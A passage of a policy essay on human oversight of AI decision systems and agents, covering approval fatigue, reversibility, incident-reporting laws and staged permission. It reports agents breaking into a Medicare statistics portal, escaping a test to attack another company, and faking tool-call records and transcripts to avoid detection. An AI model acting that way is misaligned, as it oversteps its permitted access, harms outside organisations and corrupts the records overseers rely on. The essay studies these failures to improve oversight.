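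Two real cases fit this argument. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

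Several rules also exempt software from certain safeguards because a person is in a position to catch its errors, without requiring evidence that the person catches them. Examples include the US guidance on federal hiring and the FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors.

One reply is that oversight was never meant to work alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, treats it as one safety layer among several, which works only if errors are detectable, the overseer is capable and the available interventions are effective. Article 14 similarly directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully use a reviewer to make up for bad data. This is a good answer for high-risk systems, but not for systems that fall outside that class because a person makes the final decision.

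Others accept Green's evidence but would keep the requirement and test whether it works. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require such tests. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", or designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may be careless or biased. For example, organisations would rotate overseers, have several people decide together, publish test results and let those affected go to court. This would make oversight more reliable, but having two people check each of the 5,000 decisions would take 42 reviewers.

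EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns some of these ideas into practical steps. It is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions. Among other things, it suggests that they:

- measure how many errors reviewers detect and how often they override the system
- cap each reviewer's workload per shift
- regularly insert artificial errors and record whether reviewers notice
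- let staff halt the whole system, without fear of reprisal, if they suspect a systematic fault
- have more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights.

Inserting artificial errors is probably the most useful of these, because an office could then measure its own catch rate and use it in place of the "half" in the example. Airport security does something similar by adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm also shouldn't go into production, which addresses Green's main worry. The checklist doesn't cover how long missed errors stay hidden or whether anyone can reverse them.

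### Singapore's rules for agents

A benefits system makes one kind of decision, but an AI agent might read a file, edit it and email it to a customer within a minute. The organisation using the agent can allow it to read the file, restrict its edits and require approval for the email. Singapore's guidance on agents is built around distinctions like these. It launched a framework in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version is *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator.

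The framework treats reversibility as one of several factors in how severe an agent's errors could be. An agent can easily reschedule a meeting, but emailing outsiders or entering into a contract is harder to undo. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or unusual actions and for irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. If no approver is available, the software should refuse the action by default. The framework is guidance, so an organisation can ignore this advice. It has no separate factor for how long an error would take to surface, although it recommends real-time monitoring.

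In one of its case studies, Dayos, a business software firm, applied this by rating every type of internal IT request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
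| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Access requests, in the first row, are riskier than Dayos's rating of "fully reversible" suggests. The user who confirms the action is the person who asked for the access. An administrator can revoke access at any time, but someone who wrongly received it could copy confidential files before the next audit, and that harm may be impossible to repair. The rating should therefore depend on what people could do before anyone noticed the mistake.

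Other official guidance puts less weight on whether an action is reversible. The EDPS checklist calls for a second reviewer based on the effect on people's rights. For taint tracing, IMDA recommends draft guidance on securing agents from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Taint tracing maps how untrusted data could move through a system, so that a company can see, for example, whether text on a malicious website could influence a payment. Article 14 would apply to an agent used for a high-risk purpose, but it requires only that a person be able to intervene and does not list actions that must wait for approval.

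### Making an action reversible

Software designers can change how reversible an action is, which gives them an alternative to asking for approval. They have four common methods.

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent writes an email or proposes a change, and a person sends or applies it | The person doesn't read it properly |
| Delayed execution | The software holds an action for a set time, during which someone can cancel it | Nobody notices the error before the time is up |
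| Snapshot | The software saves the earlier state so that someone can restore it | Outsiders have already acted on the change, or the agent can delete the snapshot |
| Spending limit | The software blocks payments above a set total | The agent wastes money within the limit |

Delaying an action helps only if the delay is long enough for someone to notice the error. Holding an email for 30 seconds gives the user time to spot a wrong address, but not to discover that a figure in the attachment is false. Holding a payment overnight lets an accountant compare it with the invoice, but that delay is useless when an agent has to buy tickets before they sell out.

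Spending limits cap losses in advance, though they don't reverse them. Terminal 3, a data company in IMDA's case studies, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the agent's authority. Unlike a written instruction to spend carefully, the limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or an attacker manipulates the agent.

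Programming suits these methods because developers already keep earlier versions of their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its coding agent can edit files inside a project without a separate safety check, since developers can review those edits later through version control. Work not yet saved to the version history is more vulnerable, so the automated check looks at what would be lost before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

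None of these methods can recall a message that someone has read or data that has leaked. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't replace a patient's medical history. Agents can leak data even without an attacker. When Google and the Singapore government tested an agent that filled in applications for social assistance, it often included personal details that the form didn't need. The only effective gate for such actions is one applied beforehand. Anthropic has designed its automated check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an untrusted outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

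### Approval fatigue

People asked to approve every action an agent takes soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The experiment with planted commands and users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. About 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

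Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work, so they were evidently reading them, though they may have objected to the approach rather than to any danger. A plan comes once per task and describes a goal in ordinary language, while a permission request may be one of dozens that day and consist of a line of code. To narrow this gap, Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands and their side effects in plain words. However, its permission to edit files expires at the end of a session, while its permission to run a system command can be permanent. The command permission should arguably be the shorter of the two, since a command could erase those files. Tencent partly compensates by having the agent ask again if a later command looks suspicious.

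Asking users only about irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's earlier sample, a user would see about eight requests in 1,000 actions. But the software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and people often disagree about that. Reducing the number of requests also wouldn't be enough, since the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

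Anthropic has largely replaced these requests with an automated check, which became the default for many users of its coding agent in August 2026. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers refused only six of the dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points.

The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of them. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Caution is also warranted because a flaw in a shared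 check affects every user at once, whereas different reviewers tend to make different mistakes.

### When small steps add up

Even a perfect check of each action can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Suppose an agent freeing up storage space moves old project files to a recycle bin, from which anyone can restore them for 30 days. It then shortens the bin's retention period to one day. Each step is reversible by itself, but together they permanently delete the files within two days.

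Spending can build up in the same way. If an agent needs approval only for purchases above €100, it can make 100 purchases of €50 and spend €5,000 without asking anyone. A limit on the running total prevents this. Leaks are harder to prevent. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder for one task and make the folder public for another. Someone can undo both changes, but by then a stranger may have downloaded the list. The software would have to track where sensitive data goes as well as judge each command.

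Long tasks also give errors more chances to arise and spread. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of at least one error, and a 100-step task about 63%. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads other agents to order too much or too little. Correcting the figure doesn't cancel the orders. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Intervening this often keeps errors from spreading far, but it gives up much of the benefit of an agent that can work alone for hours.

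Anthropic's check deals with part of the problem by treating linked commands as one action. If an agent writes a program and then runs it, the check examines what the program would do. It also reviews tks that one agent hands to another, first at the handoff and again when the results come back. Reviewing linked steps together is harder when they are days apart or involve different companies' software, because one check might not cover them all.

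An organisation can still look for the last point at which someone could cancel the whole sequence, and require approval there. For the storage agent, that point is the change to the retention period, so the approval request should list which files will be deleted and when. If the request mentioned only a change of settings, the user would probably approve it as quickly as usual.

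## Monitoring, withdrawing and widening permission

When a reviewer misses an error, someone with the power to restrict the system may still learn of it, but usually later and indirectly. A refused claimant may complain, a hospital may notice an odd pattern and tell the manufacturer, or a newspaper may publish the story. Regulators can also inspect a system themselves, but most of what they know about a system in use comes from the company that made it, because the company holds the records.

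Several laws require companies to report serious failures. One purpose, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), is to let authorities take corrective measures in time. Whether they can depends on which failures companies must report and when the time limit for reporting starts.

### When the clock starts

The AI Act's reporting rule (European Commission, *Article 73*) covers high-risk systems. California's SB 53 (reproduced by Counsel Stack) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) cover developers of the most capable models.

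| Rule | Event | Latest report | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it |
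| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers it |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that it happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that risk |

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, considers the New York law otherwise quite similar to California's, though New York's requires more detailed safety frameworks. A third state law, in Illinois, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois Senate Democrats say the law will have the same 72-hour and 24-hour limits as New York's.

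Irreversibility changes the reporting deadline in Article 73 only for critical infrastructure. A provider has two days to report an irreversible disruption of a power grid, but ten days to report a death, which is also irreversible. The provider may struggle to tell within two days whether engineers can restore the grid.

Every reporting deadline in the table starts when a company learns of a problem, so none of them helps people harmed before then. Suppose that the errors of the benefits office that wrongly refuses ten people a day count as a serious incident. If the provider reports on the last permitted day and the authority takes all seven days that Article 73 allows before acting, another 220 people are wrongly refused. If nobody had noticed the fault for three years before that, about 10,950 people would already have lost money.

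A deadline that runs from discovery can reward a company for not looking. Under New York's wording, a developer that has the facts can't stop the clock by putting off a formal conclusion. But a developer that never searches its logs can keep the clock from starting, because it doesn't have the facts.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

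| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
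| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent did obtain non-public files. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised, and that the prime minister complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure.

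Of the 92 days, up to 54 passed before OpenAI knew, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and nine more before the news reached senior officials. A reporting deadline can shorten only the 29 days. If the 72-hour rule had applied from 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. Under a 15-day rule, it would have been due 14 days before the email.

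The largest delay came before OpenAI's security team found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Same-day checks of agents' connections to outside systems could have saved more time than any reporting rule. The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay, and it would have been better to send the report to a named contact with the authority to act than to a public inbox.

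### Which incidents a developer must report

The US laws might not have required a report even after OpenAI found the breach. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a model that has escaped control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

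Arnold and Llerena were writing about the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company. In August, a California official told legislators that this breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach involved fewer agents and no known injury, so it probably wouldn't have met the threshold either.

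The fourth category is circular because a developer must decide whether an incident demonstrates greater catastrophic risk before it has to report it, yet officials want the report partly so that they can judge the risk themselves. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and would give agencies the power to investigate.

The main argument against a broader duty is that it would produce too many reports. A spokesperson for the California office that receives the reports told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An office that receives thousands of minor reports could easily overlook an important one. Periodic reports are a partial answer, because they don't depend on anyone recognising an incident. New York will require large developers to send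 a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another agreed schedule. But a summary can cover only the risks that the developer chose to assess.

California may tighten its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November.

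### Monitoring plans

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their life, following a written post-market monitoring plan. The law firm CMS explains that this monitoring must let providers check that their systems still comply with the Act and, where relevant, cover how they interact with other AI systems. Commission guidance on the plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

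Article 72 doesn't require a monitoring plan to include an estimate of how long each kind of error would take to surface. The guidance could recommend this, and could distinguish between two reasons for delay. Some errors stay hidden because nobody looks for them, and a provider can find these sooner by paying for checks. For example, a wrong refusal of benefits exists from the day the letter goes out, so a caseworker who decides a random sample of claims again can find it within a week. Other harms take time to develop. A patient's bones may thin over months of treatment, and checks in the first week won't reveal it.

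Records also need to last longer than the delay in admitting errors. The Act requires providers and deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for errors like those in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, which the authorities took years to admit.

### Legal power and practical ability

Under EU law, withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it takes it out of use in organisations that already have it. A national authority can order either. After a serious-incident report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which the law firm Latham & Watkins notes may include a recall. Without such a report, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the AI Act can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. It can also act against a system that complies with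 the Act but still presents a risk.

These powers don't ensure that anyone can manage without the system. Suppose the benefits office handles 1,000 claims a day and has cut its caseworkers from 50 to ten, each of whom can decide 20 claims a day. If a regulator orders the office to switch the software off, the caseworkers can decide only 200 claims a day, and after 30 working days 24,000 people are waiting. The order would protect the ten people a day whom the software wrongly refuses, but the delay might do more harm than the errors did, so a sensible regulator might leave the faulty system running.

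Keeping the staff may not be enough if they lose their skills. A study of four Polish endoscopy centres, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that withdrawing an AI system may leave patients worse off than if nobody had introduced it.

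The office could reduce its dependence by having caseworkers decide a random tenth of claims without the software. This would take five caseworkers and keep them in practice, and the office could compare their decisions with the software's. Five people couldn't replace the software, but they could handle the most urgent claims and train others. The office could also switch the software off for a day each year to find out what breaks.

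The European Union makes some allowance for developers that can't recall a model because they have published its weights. Under its new ban on AI-generated intimate images, the corrective measures it expects when people bypass a system's safeguards depend partly on how the developer released the system. This avoids requiring the impossible, but the form of release that is hardest to reverse can then carry a lighter duty to correct.

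### How many clean cases justify widening

A pilot with no errors may look like proof that a system is safe, but a short run of good results is compatible with a fairly high error rate. If each case has an independent probability *p* of error, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

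(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Utah's prescription pilots end advance approval after 100 patients for acne treatment and 250 for renewals. Even if no errors occurred in those patients, the true error rates could still be as high as 3% and 1.2%, respectively, at 95% confidence. A 3% error rate may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for a blood thinner. By the same arithmetic, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver, which is far more than California's permit stages require.

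A pilot with a few errors can still justify widening, but it needs more cases. With one error the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. One error in 500 cases therefore gives a bound of 0.95%.

The rule of three assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only half, the bound after 500 clean cases is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. If they catch 13.6%, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, the bound is about 4.4%. An office should therefore test its reviewers with artificial errors before it relies on a clean record.

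The cases must also resemble those the system will handle next. If the first 500 patients are mostly young and healthy, their results are weak evidence of how the system will perform on patients in their eighties. A new version of the software raises the same problem, and strictly speaking the count should begin again for whatever the update affects. But a developer that can restart the count whenever it likes can also discard its failures. A system with a 0.6% error rate has about a 5% chance of handling 500 cases without an error. In 20 attempts, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once. A regulator should therefore look at every attempt, not just the last one.

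Finally, the rule works only for harms that someone can attribute to the system case by case. Suppose 2% of similar patients, or ten in 500 on average, would go to hospital within three months even without the system. If 15 of the 500 patients in a pilot go, the system may have harmed five of them, but chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8% of the time. To detect this kind of harm, a pilot needs a comparison group and usually many more patients.

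### Harms that outlast the pilot

A pilot that enrols 50 patients a week reaches 500 after ten weeks. If a drug takes twelve weeks to cause a particular harm, nobody in the pilot can have shown it yet, so the bound of 0.6% doesn't apply to that harm. The regulator should count only the patients whom doctors have followed for at least twelve weeks.

| End of week | Patients started | Followed for 12 weeks | Upper bound if none shows the harm |
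|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0 | None |
| 14 | 500 | 100 | 3% |
| 16 | 500 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 22 | 500 | 500 | 0.6% |

The regulator therefore has to wait until week 22 for the evidence it seemed to have in week 10. If it instead lets the company enrol 500 patients a week from week 10, another 6,000 will have started the drug by week 22. Some of the first 500 would probably have shown the harm before then, so the regulator might stop enrolment early, but by that time thousands could already be taking the drug.

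A threshold based only on the number of patients also gives a company a reason to enrol them quickly. At 250 patients a week, the pilot would reach 500 in two weeks, leaving even less time to detect slow harms. A threshold should specify both a number of cases and a minimum follow-up period for each.

### Whether the system can edit the evidence

A clean record is weak evidence if the AI system helped to write it. A system can't change the fact that a crash happened or the result of a laboratory test, but an agent writes the summary of what it did and may be able to change its own activity log.

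| Signal | Could the system influence it? | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | It can't change the fact that the crash happened | None |
| Laboratory result | Not the result, but perhaps who gets a test | Days to weeks |
| Ruling on an appeal | Not the ruling, but a vague refusal letter may discourage appeals | Months |
| Reviewer's agreement | Yes, if the reviewer sees only what the system gathered | Minutes to days |
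| Log on a separate server | Only if the system can gain access to it | Seconds |
| The system's own report | Yes | Seconds |

The office of US Representative Casar cites findings that agents in the Hugging Face breach faked records of their tool calls and tried to alter transcripts, and that none of them alerted a human. According to the same findings, testing continued after OpenAI's security systems had twice flagged suspicious activity.

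A system can also distort the evidence without any tampering. If lending software refuses an applicant, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so it can count the approved borrowers who defaulted but not the good borrowers it turned away. The bank could estimate that number by approving a small random sample of the applicants the software would refuse, accepting that some of them will default. A medical pilot could order blood tests for a random sample of patients instead of only those the AI flags as at risk.

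Independent signals tend to arrive later than the system's own records, so a regulator needs both but should use them differently. If an agent's log records a deleted database, the regulator has good reason to stop the agent at once, even though the log might be wrong. But a month without problems in the log isn't a good reason to give the agent more access until someone has checked the databases directly.

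### A staged-permission rule

EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment offers a model for widening permission gradually. Under the "step by step" principle in Directive 2001/18/EC, developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and take the next step only if an evaluation of the earlier ones supports it. A modified plant typically goes from the laboratory and greenhouse to field trials before anyone can sell it. Applicants must assess delayed effects, including any that appear only after a release has ended. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal.

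A similar rule for AI would need conditions for entry, widening, narrowing and exit. The next table sets them out for an invented service that renews prescriptions, using the numbers above.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Entry | At most 500 patients, 50 a week. The company lists the serious harms it can foresee, how long each takes to appear and which independent signal would reveal it. Clinics have room to take every patient back, and insurance covers injuries. |
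| Widening | Doctors have followed all 500 patients for at least twelve weeks. The upper bound on serious errors is below a figure fixed in advance. An official makes the decision, using laboratory and hospital data. |
| Narrowing | A serious harm that the service may have caused, an altered log or missing test results return it to the previous stage the same day. The investigation comes afterwards. |
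| Exit | Permission ends after a year unless an official renews it. If it ends, the company contacts every patient who still has a supply, and keeps its records for several years. |

The entry conditions cover withdrawal and repair while both are still easy to arrange. If the company can't name a signal that would reveal a harm, the drug should stay off the list, because no number of apparently clean cases could show whether that harm was occurring.

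A regulator should widen permission one change at a time. It could admit more patients, add riskier drugs or reduce physicians' checks, but if it did all three at once and errors rose, it wouldn't know which change to reverse. Like the adaptive speed limits described earlier, the cap on patients should depend on the evidence rather than a timetable. The acceptable error rate should depend on what the service replaces. An upper bound of 0.6% on the service's rate of serious errors is a good reason to widen if clinics make such errors in 1% of renewals, but a poor one if they make them in 0.1%.

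Narrowing permission needs less evidence than widening it because a mistaken pause is usually easier to correct than a continuing harm. The exception is a service that people can't safely go without, such as blood thinner renewals, where narrowing should send requests to a physician rather than stop them. The rule treats missing test results as unfavorable because a company could otherwise avoid unfavorable results by not collecting any.

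If a permission has an expiry date, whoever wants the service to continue must apply to renew it. Without one, a regulator that is short of staff leaves the permission in place by default. But an expiry date is credible only if patients can go elsewhere, so the official should check each year that clinics still have room for them.

Staging also has drawbacks. In the two decades after the directive took effect, EU farmers grew almost no genetically modified crops apart from one insect-resistant maize. Political opposition explains much of this, but the example shows that a staged process can become a ban in practice if officials never approve the next step. For the prescription service, every week of waiting leaves some patients without a renewal that the AI could have given them safely. The regulator could limit the delay by committing to decide within, say, 30 days of the last patient's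 twelve-week check, and to publish its reasons if it refuses.
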